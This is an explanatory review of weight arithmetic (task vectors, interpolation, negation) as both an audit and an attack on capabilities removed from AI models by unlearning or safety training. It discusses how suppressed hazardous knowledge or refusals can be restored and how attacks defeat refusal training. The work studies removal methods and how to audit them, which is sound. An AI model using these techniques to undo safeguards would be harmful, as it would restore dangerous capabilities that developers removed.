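# Weight arithmetic as an attack and an audit for capabilities removed from AI models

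## Background: task vectors, weight interpolation and capability removal

Weight arithmetic means adding, subtracting and averaging the parameters of related neural networks to change what the resulting network can do. Engineers adopted it because it combines models with little computation and no further training. It matters for AI safety because developers also change parameters to remove capabilities, such as knowledge useful for building a weapon, the text of a copyrighted novel, or the readiness to answer a dangerous request. Anyone who has the parameters from before and after such a change can use the same arithmetic to check whether the capability is gone or to restore it.

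A "removed" capability may have been erased, so that nothing of it remains in the parameters, or suppressed, so that it is still there but its use is blocked. Someone who sees only the model's answers may not be able to tell the difference, so the parameters themselves are worth examining.

### Models as lists of numbers

A neural network computes its output by combining the input with a large set of stored numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), lists downloadable language models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights. A model's architecture fixes how many weights it has and what each one does. The weights of two models with the same architecture therefore form two lists whose entries correspond one to one, so it makes sense to add, subtract or average them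 entry by entry.

Training usually happens in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, and shorter rounds of further training, known as fine-tuning, adapt it to particular uses. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the name "task vector" to the difference that one such round makes:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

Here θ (theta) stands for the whole list of weights and τ (tau) for the list of changes. Anyone can add the changes to a model of the same architecture, scaled up or down by a number λ (lambda):

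θ_new = θ + λτ

Adding a task vector to the starting model with λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model. Vectors for different tasks can also be added to the same model. When Ilharco and colleagues did this with pairs of image-recognition tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and the best model they built from all eight of their tasks kept 91.2%. Negation subtracts the vector, θ_new = θ − λτ, and makes the model worse at the task. According to *Task Vector Bases* (2025), researchers have since applied negation to toxicity, social bias and hallucination.

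Crisostomi (2026) partly explains why weight arithmetic works in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*. Under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates a step along the gradient, the direction in which training would move the weights.

In the case of a removal, "before" is the original model, which still has the capability, and "after" is the treated model. The task vector τ = θ_treated − θ_original is then the removal itself, written out as numbers. Weighted averages of the two models all lie on one straight line:

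θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_treated = θ_original + ατ

Values of α (alpha) between 0 and 1 give interpolation, a blend of the two models. Values below 0 or above 1 give extrapolation, which continues the line between the models past one end. Suppose a model had only three weights, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the removal changed them to 1.8, −1.0 and 0.9. The task vector is (−0.2, 0, 0.4). The halfway model, at α = 0.5, has weights 1.9, −1.0 and 0.7. Setting α to −1 subtracts the task vector from the original model, which moves the weights away from the treated model to 2.2, −1.0 and 0.1. Negating a task vector in this way is therefore a form of extrapolation.

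### Loss barriers and linear mode connectivity

A point on the line through two models' weights is not guaranteed to be a working model, partly because the units inside a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their connections does not change what the network computes. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L equivalent arrangements for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. Two networks trained separately will almost certainly end up with unrelated arrangements, so averaging their weights blends units with different functions.

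To find out whether a given line is usable, researchers measure the loss (a score for how wrong a model's predictions are) or the error rate at points along it. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined the height of the barrier between two networks as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the endpoints:

barrier = max over α of E(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − ½ [E(θ₁) + E(θ₂)]

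Two networks are linearly mode connected when error rises by about zero along the straight line between their weights. A "mode" is a low-loss solution that training has reached, and the low-loss region around it is often called a basin. Frankle and colleagues checked thirty evenly spaced points along the line and counted two networks as connected if error rose by less than 2%.

Their formula suits two models that perform about equally well, but an original model and its treated version perform differently, at least on the material the developer wanted removed. If the error on that material rises evenly from 40% at the original to 75% at the treated model, the highest point on the path is the treated model itself and the mean of the endpoints is 57.5%. The formula then gives a barrier of 17.5 points even though the path has no bump. Song and Zheng subtract the worse endpoint instead, which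 avoids this false alarm but can miss a real bump that stays below that endpoint. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) compares the loss at each point on the path with the average of the two endpoint losses, weighted by the point's position. This last measure seems right for comparing models before and after a removal, because it counts a barrier only where the loss rises above what the endpoints would lead one to expect.

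Whether two models are connected depends heavily on how much training they share. Frankle and colleagues made two copies of each of several image classifiers and trained both copies on the same data in different random orders. When they split the copies before any training, networks midway between the two copies did no better than guessing, except in the case of a small digit recogniser. This drop in accuracy disappeared when they trained the network for a while before copying it, for 3% of training with ResNet-20, a small classifier, and 20% with the larger ResNet-50. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers gave the copies of two networks a full-length training run after the split and found the same result.

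This extends to fine-tuning, since all the fine-tuned versions of a model share its pretraining. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, started from a network pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new tasks, including sketches and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between the two versions fine-tuned on the same task, but clear barriers between two networks trained on that task from random weights, even when both started from the same ones.

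The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together. On one set of real-world images, the distance between them was 193, against 815 for the pair trained from scratch. This partly explains the result. Song and Zheng give a standard bound under which the loss of an average exceeds the average of the losses by at most (K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where K limits how sharply the loss surface curves, so the limit on any barrier shrinks as the models get closer. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because on the chest X-rays the two distances were similar, at 200 and 255, and the networks trained from scratch still had a barrier. A shared start also keeps the hidden units in matching positions, which distance alone does not capture.

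Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. The evidence for language models is slightly more mixed. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuning from a single pretrained model can end in any of a small set of basins, so the resulting models are usually, but not always, connected. Song and Zheng list the strong connectivity of large language models as something theory has yet to explain.

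A barrier can also provide information about how two models work. Lubana and colleagues added a small box to many of the training pictures, at a position that indicated the correct label, so a classifier could use the box instead of the picture. They then fine-tuned the classifier on pictures without boxes. With small or medium step sizes, the fine-tuned model generally stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. In one set-up, where 60% of the original training pictures had a box, the fine-tuned model still gave the label the box indicated 90% of the time when the researchers kept the box in the test images but replaced the picture behind it. Large steps produced a barrier and a model that ignored the box. Even small steps did the same when every original training picture had a box, because that classifier had learned nothing about the pictures themselves and had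 to find a new mechanism. When the researchers used a training method designed to put a barrier between the new model and the old one, the 90% fell to about 9%, roughly chance for ten classes.

From this they conjecture that two models with no linear connection must use different mechanisms, so that they respond to different features of the input. They prove this only for a simplified one-layer case and support it elsewhere with experiments. They do not claim the converse, although Song and Zheng's survey reads them as claiming it. A barrier between an original and a treated model would be evidence that something inside has changed. A smooth line is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because two models can be connected and still work differently.

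### How developers remove capabilities

Unlearning changes a trained model to remove specific data, knowledge or skills. The developer specifies a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. Ideally, the resulting model would behave as if it had been trained without the forget set. Retraining usually costs too much, so nearly all methods approximate this result by adjusting the existing weights.

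Much of the research measures success on a few shared benchmarks. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, some of whom the model must forget. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses news articles and the Harry Potter books and scores six properties, including whether an outsider can still tell that the text was in the training data. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), as published in *The WMDP Benchmark*, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) used it recently.

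The most direct family of methods raises the model's loss on the forget set. Ordinary training lowers the loss by gradient descent; gradient ascent runs the procedure in the other direction, in the hope of roughly reverting what the model learned. The trouble is that loss has no ceiling. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that gradient ascent soon wrecks the whole model, which begins to produce gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, minimises

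(2/β) · E[log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)]

where E is the average over the forget set, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being changed gives to text y after prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the original model, and β (beta) is a positive setting. Once the model gives a forget-set answer a much lower probability than the original did, the ratio is close to zero and the pressure on that example fades. As β shrinks toward zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. On TOFU it was the first approach to give reasonable results when forgetting half the data. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes NPO as suppressing the likelihood of unwanted output, and the wording is apt, since the formula constrains only what comes out of the model. Lee and colleagues found NPO especially effective against memorised text and facts, though it often left detectable signs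 that the model had trained on them.

A second family of methods disrupts the model's internal representations, the activations that pass from one layer to the next. The best known is RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. On hazardous text, RMU trains the activations at a chosen layer toward a fixed random direction with a large magnitude, which later layers have difficulty processing. On harmless text, it penalises any departure from the original activations. It updates only three layers. With the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, while accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Scores on virology and computer security, the closest legitimate subjects, fell much further. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to find the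 missing knowledge in the activations, and these did barely better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide information. That is a reasonable inference about the activations, but the experiment did not test the effect of changing the weights after RMU.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to harmful behaviour in general. Circuit breakers train the model's activations during a harmful answer to point at right angles to the original model's, so that the answer becomes incoherent partway through. On Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they reduced the average success rate across the paper's tests, most of them attacks, from 38.1% to 3.8%.

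Safety training, the third family, teaches refusal. Developers train the model to prefer better responses, using examples of good and bad responses or people's comparisons of pairs of responses. For a dangerous request, the better response is to decline. Zou and colleagues argue that this training does not delete knowledge, because anyone who gets past the refusal can still reach the internal states that lead to a harmful answer. Their measurements support this, since the refusal-trained Llama model complied with 12.4% of harmful requests without an attack and 91.2% under an attack on its internal representations.

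All of these methods start from the original weights, and most include a term meant to preserve the model's other behaviour. Many treated models are therefore probably close to their originals and in the same basin, though none of the connectivity experiments above involved unlearning, and a method as disruptive as RMU might well create a barrier. Subtracting the whole task vector from the treated model returns the original by definition, so it proves nothing about whether removal can be reversed. The informative cases are those in which someone undoes only part of the change or has to guess its direction without the original weights.

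## Setting up the audit: the claim, the comparison models and who holds which weights

Whether a partial reversal has uncovered anything depends on what the developer claimed. "We removed the capability" can mean three things, and an auditor needs different evidence for each.

### Three claims about removal

The behaviour claim is that the treated model does not show the capability. An auditor tests it by asking the model questions and scoring the answers. The resistance claim is that the capability is hard to restore. This claim is not definite until the developer specifies who would try to restore the capability and with what resources. The equivalence claim is that nobody could distinguish the treated model from one that never had the capability. A developer who trains a model to refuse normally makes the behaviour claim and perhaps some version of the resistance claim.

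The equivalence claim has a standard formal version, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) review in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, A the training procedure and U the removal procedure. For every set R of possible weights, the removal must satisfy

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. When ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) are near zero, removal is about as likely as retraining to produce any given result. The definition uses probabilities because two training runs with different random seeds end at different weights, so there is no single correct list of numbers to match. It does not demand wrong answers either. A model that never saw the forget set may get some of its questions right by generalising, and then the treated model should get them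 right too.

These claims make it possible to test whether a removal suppressed a capability or erased it. The removal suppressed the capability if the behaviour claim holds but the capability is still in the weights, which makes it easier to restore than to teach to a model that never had it. The removal erased the capability if the equivalence claim holds. Resistance alone does not prove erasure, because a capability can be very hard to restore and still be in the weights.

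A model can pass behavioural tests and still contain the knowledge it was meant to lose. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small language models the birthplaces of invented people, then trained only the upper layers to hide these facts, which remained in the frozen lower layers. Kaleem compared the resulting models with models that had never learned the facts. On the score used, 0.5 means that a test cannot distinguish two models. Questions about the birthplaces scored between 0.51 and 0.58, while tests of the models' internal activations and of how quickly they relearned the facts scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

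The same tests gave conflicting results on real removal methods. After NPO, and after RMU on the one model where it worked, simple classifiers found no more trace of the facts in the activations than in those of a model that had never been taught them, yet the treated models relearned the facts much faster than that model learned them. The treated models also failed the equivalence claim in an unexpected direction. The never-taught version of GPT-2 Small gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about one chance in 8,000, while the two versions treated with NPO averaged −33 and −36. A lack of training on a person would not explain why a model gives that person's true birthplace such a low probability.

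Other papers define suppression and erasure differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning can. NPO and RMU erase capabilities by that criterion, though they may only suppress them under the definition used here. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate level, where the internal representations are weaker but someone may still recover part of the knowledge. An auditor therefore has to check which definition a developer is using before testing the claim.

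### Why recovery needs a comparison

An attack that raises a model's score may have uncovered something hidden or taught the model something new. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, separated these explanations using small image classifiers. They tried to remove a set of unusual airplane pictures, after which accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%. Further training on the retain set, which contained none of the removed pictures, brought several of the treated classifiers back to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained without the pictures stayed at about 50% after the same further training, so the recovery must have come from information left in the treated classifiers. Typical airplane pictures would not have separated the two explanations, because the retrained classifier already recognised nearly all of them.

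Moving a treated model's weights 30% of the way toward the original's mixes in weights from a model that has the capability, so some of the capability might appear even if the treated model held none. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) mixed the weights of a model that had learned some invented facts with those of a retrained model that had not. More of the mixtures passed their test for leftover knowledge as the retrained model's share grew. The auditor should therefore move the retrained reference toward the original by the same fraction and count only the treated model's recovery beyond that of the reference.

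Kaleem's scale for placing a model between two known cases is useful here:

recovered share = (d(tested) − d(absent)) / (d(present) − d(absent))

Here d is a score, "present" is the original model and "absent" is the reference. For this purpose, the reference should have gone through the same arithmetic as the tested model. Suppose the original answers 64% of questions correctly, and the treated model answers 31% before the arithmetic and 46% after it. If the reference scores 25% after the same arithmetic, the recovered share is 21/39, or 54%. If it scores 42%, the share is 4/22, or 18%, and most of the apparent recovery has another explanation. The scale becomes unstable when the original and the reference score nearly the same.

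### The models an audit needs

Running the test on the original model checks that the test works. Kaleem's early results came from faulty code that misaligned the input text, so the model that had learned every fact appeared to know only 38% of those in the forget set. After the fix, the model scored 100%. Without a model that certainly had the knowledge, an auditor could easily mistake such a fault for successful removal.

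The treated model's score before any arithmetic is the starting point. The retrained reference shows how much of the capability the remaining data would have produced anyway, and how much the attack itself supplies. The audit should compare scores rather than weights, since a successfully treated model can lie far from the reference in weight space. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) found that measures of forgetting did not change smoothly along the straight line between most unlearned models and the retrained one, even when both were similarly useful.

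The last model is a copy of the treated model moved by the same distance in a random direction:

θ_random = θ_treated + ‖Δ‖ · u

where Δ is the change that the arithmetic made and u is a random direction of length 1. If the capability returns here too, the block gives way to any disturbance of that size. This would still be a serious weakness, but it would not show that the arithmetic had found the direction of the removal.

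In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), much of the apparent removal of cybersecurity knowledge was general damage, which random changes also caused. A targeted edit lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to 26.8%, close to guessing, and a random Gaussian control lowered it to 32.4%. The edit and the control each produced empty responses to about nine in ten of the same 100 prompts.

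A random direction is still a fairly weak control, because real training does not move weights at random. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, add two controls that need little compute: repeating the original fine-tuning with a new random seed, and updating the model on 200 fresh records. They measured how far each moved the loss on the forget set, as a share of the movement that exact retraining causes. The new seed had almost no effect, but the routine update, which deleted nothing, produced 13% of the movement on a set of research abstracts and 6% on a set of books.

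### When retraining is unaffordable

Whoever trains the reference model must first decide which examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish removing particular examples from removing a whole behaviour. In the first case, the reference is a model trained without those examples. In the second, it is a model trained without any example of that behaviour. *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) also treats the deletion of individual records as a separate problem with its own reference. A person's records are easy to list, but the passages that teach a model to help with a biological weapon are not, since many of them also teach ordinary biology. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about Spiderman. A developer could exclude every copyrighted image and still have to decide whether to exclude photographs of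 people in Halloween costumes. Triantafillou and colleagues doubt that a natural set of examples exists for very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images.

Even with a clear list, retraining may cost too much, and the best substitute then depends on when the model acquired the capability. If it came from fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage, starting from the base model. The base model also lacks the capability and needs no further training, but it lacks everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, going back to the base model raised the loss to 6.6 on the facts the model should have kept, compared with 2.4 for the retrained reference.

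Another option is to retrain in a few representative cases. Gulati and Wunder use these runs to check the test. An auditor can then apply it to removals that take less compute, without retraining each time. They accept that an audit without these runs provides weaker evidence. Their results come from fine-tuning models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so an auditor of a much larger model would have to assume that the test still works at that size.

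Invented facts that no model has ever seen can also replace the missing reference. Yang and Yeung measure how much higher the treated model's loss is than the base model's, on the facts it should have forgotten and on invented facts of the same kind. A significantly smaller increase on the supposedly forgotten facts suggests leftover knowledge. In all 45 cases of a final check on unused phrasings, this comparison flagged the model that still had the knowledge, and in 44 it passed the retrained reference.

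The comparison works only if the remaining data give no clue to the forgotten facts. On TOFU, a retrained model can partly infer the missing answers from the style of the others, so its loss on the missing answers is only about 0.5 to 2, compared with 8 on new questions. The comparison therefore rejected every candidate. Yang and Yeung recommend reporting such cases as "uncertified", which seems right. Without a usable reference, an auditor can still test the behaviour and resistance claims but should leave the equivalence claim open.

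### Who holds which weights

Gulati and Wunder distinguish between evaluators who see only the released model's outputs, those who can also compare them with the earlier model's outputs, and those who can inspect parameters. Weight arithmetic needs the parameters, so an auditor who can only query the two models cannot use it. The table lists the four most likely positions.

| Who | Weights held | What arithmetic makes possible | What is missing |
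|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Original, treated, base and intermediate checkpoints | Every test, including comparison with a retrained reference if affordable | Often the budget to retrain |
| Outside auditor with two checkpoints | Original and treated | The exact weight difference, interpolation, partial and full reversal | A reference, unless someone trains one |
| Downloader with one model | Treated | Random changes, or task vectors from the downloader's own fine-tuning | The direction of the removal |
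| Downloader with a related model | Treated, plus the base model or an earlier release | An approximate reversal, or an exact one if the earlier release is the original | A way to separate the removal from other training |

Anyone who holds the original model has no need for the attack, because full reversal would only give them a model they can already run. So if a developer publishes a model, discovers a dangerous capability and replaces the model with a treated version, people who kept the first download still have the capability.

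Weight arithmetic is a threat mainly when someone with the treated model also has a related checkpoint. Developers of open models often release a base model alongside a safety-trained one, and the difference between them contains the safety training together with everything else that changed. If the dangerous knowledge came from pretraining, the base model already has it, but arithmetic might combine that knowledge with the later model's skill at following instructions. Someone with only the treated model has to use another method. Siddiqui and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who has the treated weights, the retain set and at most part of the forget set. If a developer keeps all of a model's weights private, outsiders can do none of this unless the weights leak.

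Weight arithmetic is mainly useful as an audit tool for people with privileged access, because the most informative comparisons need the original model. Giving an auditor that model is a security risk, since it still has the capability. Tests of outputs alone are safer but easier to fool. Yang and Yeung took a model with its knowledge intact and lowered the scores of the forbidden answers by a fixed amount. It passed their full set of output tests in 12 of 45 cases.

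### What to fix beforehand

An auditor who tries many mixtures and reports the most dramatic one will tend to exaggerate recovery, so the plan should list the coefficients in advance. Cheng and Amiri, for example, evaluate 16 evenly spaced points between their endpoints. The auditor may also search for the worst case, as an attacker would, but should then run the same search on the reference and the random copy. It is safer to choose the coefficient on one set of questions and report the result on another.

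The questions should include wording that the removal did not use. Yang and Yeung found that even when removal looked adequate on familiar phrasings, the models' loss on new paraphrases was 2.82 nats (units of natural-log probability) below the level for a model that had never learned the facts, which suggests that they retained them.

Control tasks should cover the retain set, general ability and the share of empty or invalid answers. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, four of seven strengths of gradient ascent passed, on average, a test for traces of the deleted records, but all four ruined the model. They multiplied its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on the retained records by at least 12.7.

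Auditors should test a recovery threshold on the control models before using it to judge a removal. The retrained reference met Yang and Yeung's first set of fixed limits in only 1 of 45 cases. Even the model that had learned all the facts failed the limit for retained knowledge in 41 cases, because it had never memorised them well enough to meet it. Yang and Yeung then measured how much the reference varied between training runs and found a typical gap of 0.93 nats, ranging from 0.82 to 2.92 across model families. A recovery smaller than the gap between two retraining runs is not good evidence of hidden knowledge.

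The plan should also say how to combine results. Gulati and Wunder require a single model to pass all the criteria, because averaged scores may not match any actual model. In one setting, the averages over three runs met the limits for both targeted forgetting and usefulness, but only one of the three models met both. If the plan has to change partway through, the auditor should disclose the change. Kaleem relaxed a limit on general damage after the first NPO runs had failed it, then marked every model selected under the looser limit and reported those results separately.

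## Interpolating between the original and the treated model

The simplest test for an auditor who holds both models is to mix their weights in different proportions and measure how the scores change. This shows how forgetting and damage build up as the weights move from the original to the treated model. An attacker who has the original does not need this test.

### Building and scoring the path

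The auditor builds a series of models on the straight line between the two:

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ_original + t θ_treated

Interpolation uses the line introduced earlier, where t replaces α and runs from 0 at the original model to 1 at the treated model. The auditor picks evenly spaced values of t and runs the same tests on the model at each value, covering the forget set, the retain set and general ability. The models at the two ends should reproduce the scores already on record. If they do not, the code that loads or averages the weights probably has a fault.

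Some forget scores are much better than others. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared 12 of them on 60 versions of a small language model, half of which had learned the TOFU facts. ROUGE, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct text, ranked a model with the knowledge above a model without it 79% of the time. Extraction strength did so 92% of the time and was the most reliable score overall. This score is one minus the share of the correct answer that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, also recommend extraction strength, because its values before an attack on the model best predicted its values afterwards.

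Wang and colleagues use interpolation to compare removal methods that do different amounts of damage. They mix each treated model with its original until it keeps a set share of its retain score, then measure how much forgetting is left. In one test, Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of TOFU, and its extraction strength on that material was 0.77 before treatment. Gradient ascent reduced extraction strength to nearly zero on both the forget set and the retain set. Once mixing had restored roughly 90% of the retain score, extraction strength on the forget set was back up to 0.70 for gradient ascent, compared with only 0.11 for NPO. Nearly all the forgetting from gradient ascent therefore came with general damage, which the endpoint scores alone would have shown less clearly. *GRU* (2025) uses the same procedure with retention targets of 85%, 90% and 95%.

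### Errors that distort the curve

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the network's activations using means and variances stored during training. Averaging two models' weights changes the activations, so the stored statistics no longer fit and the blend may fail for reasons unrelated to the removal. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, found that these statistics had an important effect on the shape of the interpolation curve. The usual remedy is to recalculate them for every blend, which *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) does by passing the whole training set through each one. In an unlearning audit, using only retain data is probably safer, because the correction then does not depend on the forget set. Llama and similar language models do not have this problem because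 they normalise each input separately and store no running averages.

*REPAIR* (2022) addresses a related fault called variance collapse, in which the units of a blended network vary much less from input to input than the same units in either parent network. If the responses of two matching units are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and this shrinkage can compound from layer to layer. *REPAIR* corrects it by rescaling the units using means and standard deviations measured in the two parents. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) also warns that naive interpolation can break normalisation in this way. The effect should usually be milder between an original and its treated version, because they share nearly all their training, but an auditor who sees every score dip near the midpoint should check for it.

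Rounding can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If a weight differs by one such step between the two models, every blend rounds to one model's value or the other's, and the weight jumps at the midpoint. Computing and running the blends in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this.

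The last common error is to test too few points. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* uses 11, including the endpoints, which was enough for its own experiments, but a bump narrower than 0.1 could fall between two points at that spacing. Wang and colleagues save time with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of t containing the blend they want. This works if the scores move in one direction along the path, as theirs roughly did, but it could miss a bump. If a score drops sharply between two points, the auditor can add more points there, as long as the plan specifies in advance when to do so.

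### Where forgetting appears

Cheng and Amiri applied this procedure to language models using TOFU with forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%, both parts of MUSE, and the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They used five removal methods: gradient ascent, GradDiff (gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set), NPO, a simplified version of NPO called SimNPO, and RMU. Some of the original models came from a collection that Dorna and colleagues published, which includes Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on TOFU. Cheng and Amiri also studied classifiers for photographs, for drug interactions described in medical text, and for statements about pairs of images. They tested each path at 16 points.

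On the paths from original to treated language models, the blends behaved much like the original for a large part of the way, and strong forgetting appeared only after the weights had moved past some threshold. The retain scores followed a different pattern from the forget scores. On MUSE, the ability to recite the text fell earlier than the ability to answer questions about it. On TOFU, word overlap similarly improved earlier and more smoothly than a statistical comparison with the retrained model. Cheng and Amiri conclude that unlearning first suppresses the surface form of the text and only later affects the underlying knowledge.

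The threshold is a reason to test more than a few blends, but it does not prove that the network contains some kind of switch. Wang and colleagues measured extraction strength on TOFU along the same kind of path and found that it changed smoothly and mostly in one direction. The two studies used different models, methods and scores, any of which could explain the disagreement. Scoring is an obvious candidate because the statistical comparison on TOFU produces a p-value, which stays near zero until the treated model's answers are already close to the retrained model's and then climbs steeply. The p-value could therefore show a threshold even if the model changed evenly.

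The structure of a network can have a similar effect. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied image classifiers on the path from random starting weights to trained ones, where the error often stays at the level of guessing until close to the end. In a network with r layers and small starting weights, moving a fraction α of the way scales the signal from the input by about α^r, because every layer multiplies it. The bias terms added at the last layer scale only by α. Halfway along the path for a ten-layer network, the signal is at about 0.1% of its final strength and the biases are at 50%, so the biases determine the answer. Removing the biases shortened or eliminated the plateau in error. An original language model's weights are far from random, so this calculation does not carry over directly, but it shows that an even change in the weights can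 produce a very uneven change in behaviour.

Recitation may also fall first simply because a long passage has more places for a mistake than a short answer. Suppose the probability of getting each word right drops from 99% to 95%. The chance of reciting 100 words without a mistake falls from 37% to 0.6%, while the chance of giving a correct three-word answer falls only from 97% to 86%. MUSE measures overlap rather than perfect recitation, so the real difference would be smaller, but in the same direction. The order that Cheng and Amiri observed might therefore reflect this difference in length rather than two stages of unlearning.

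"First" and "later" also refer here to positions on the straight line between the two models' weights. Training follows a curved path from one model to the other, so the blends are not snapshots of the treated model at earlier stages. To find out what unlearning removes first, a developer would have to test checkpoints saved during training.

The retrained reference model provides a scale for these curves. For the news articles in MUSE, Lee and colleagues report that the original model scores 58.4 for recitation and 63.9 for knowledge, while a model trained without the articles scores 20.8 and 33.1. An auditor should mark these levels on the plot, because a curve that falls to zero ends well below the scores of a model that never saw the articles.

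### Paths between two treated models

Much of Cheng and Amiri's study concerns paths between two treated models. They treat one original model twice, with different random seeds or different methods, and connect the results. Some paths are straight, and others are curves, which need further training to find a good midpoint. The aim is to see whether the two treated models lie in the same basin, so a barrier can be either a rise in loss on the retain set or a fall in loss on the forget set. These results do not show how a model changes between its original and treated states.

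Paths between two treated models that differed only in random seed were usually smooth. With NPO and SimNPO on MUSE, the models along the path also forgot well and kept their retain scores. With gradient ascent, GradDiff and RMU, some of the smooth paths connected models that had not unlearned well. Barriers were larger when the two treatments used different training procedures. The highest point on the path averaged 3.0 above the worse end when only the seed differed, and 8.8 when only one treatment presented its examples in a planned order.

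The path between the original and the treated model may be smooth simply because the treated model forgot little. With a 1% forget set and a 1-billion-parameter model, the highest barrier was 18.1. There was no barrier with a 10% forget set and an 8-billion-parameter model, but larger removals on larger models also worked less well.

The most striking result in the study is about privacy. Along a path between two RMU-treated models on the MUSE news articles, recitation, knowledge and retain scores hardly changed, while the privacy score swung between −100 and +100. Lee and colleagues define this score, as a percentage, by

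PrivLeak = (AUC_treated − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

Here AUC is the chance that a test based on the least likely words in a passage rates a forget-set passage as less familiar than an unseen one. In their experiments it was 0.47 for the retrained model, close to a coin toss. It was about 0 for the original, where the forget set almost always looked more familiar, which gives the original a score of about −100. A score of +100 would need an AUC of about 0.94. The forget set would then look strangely unfamiliar, and an outsider could also tell from this that someone had tampered with the model. So some models on Cheng and Amiri's path exposed the forget set as clearly as an untreated model normally would, even though their other scores did not show this.

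Some of this swing may come from the test itself. *EvoMU* (2026) notes that results can vary widely with the choice of passages. Dorna and colleagues found the same kind of test good at detecting knowledge but unstable when they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, with a stability score of 0.48 out of 1. The test is also very sensitive to details of the treatment. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on news articles, NPO scored +105.8 with one method of protecting the retain set and −95.8 with another. An auditor should therefore repeat the privacy test on several samples of text before drawing conclusions from a swing. Omitting the test would be worse, because models that score about the same on recall may differ greatly in what they reveal about their training data.

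Cheng and Amiri also tried using these paths to improve unlearning. They averaged two NPO-treated models with three models from the path between them. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 24.1% to 21.5%, but this is not a meaningful gain because both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. But when they fine-tuned both models on general Wikipedia text, the averaged model retained its unlearning better than the ordinary NPO model.

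### Comparing treated models with a retrained one

Cheng and Amiri then interpolated linearly between treated models and a retrained one. The forget scores changed smoothly only for NPO. Following Lubana and colleagues' work on connectivity and mechanisms, they conclude that NPO's mechanism is similar to that of retraining, but that most methods work by a different one.

The conclusion about the other methods is plausible, but the one about NPO goes too far. A smooth line can connect two models that work differently, and other tests do separate NPO from retraining. Dorna and colleagues used a privacy scale on which the retrained TOFU model scores 1.00. NPO scored 0.06, slightly below the untreated original's 0.10. SimNPO scored 0.63 and RMU 0.50, although neither had a smooth line to the retrained model in Cheng and Amiri's study. Dorna and colleagues did not tune any method for privacy,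 so NPO might do better with other settings. Still, its low score fits Kaleem's finding that NPO made true birthplaces abnormally improbable.

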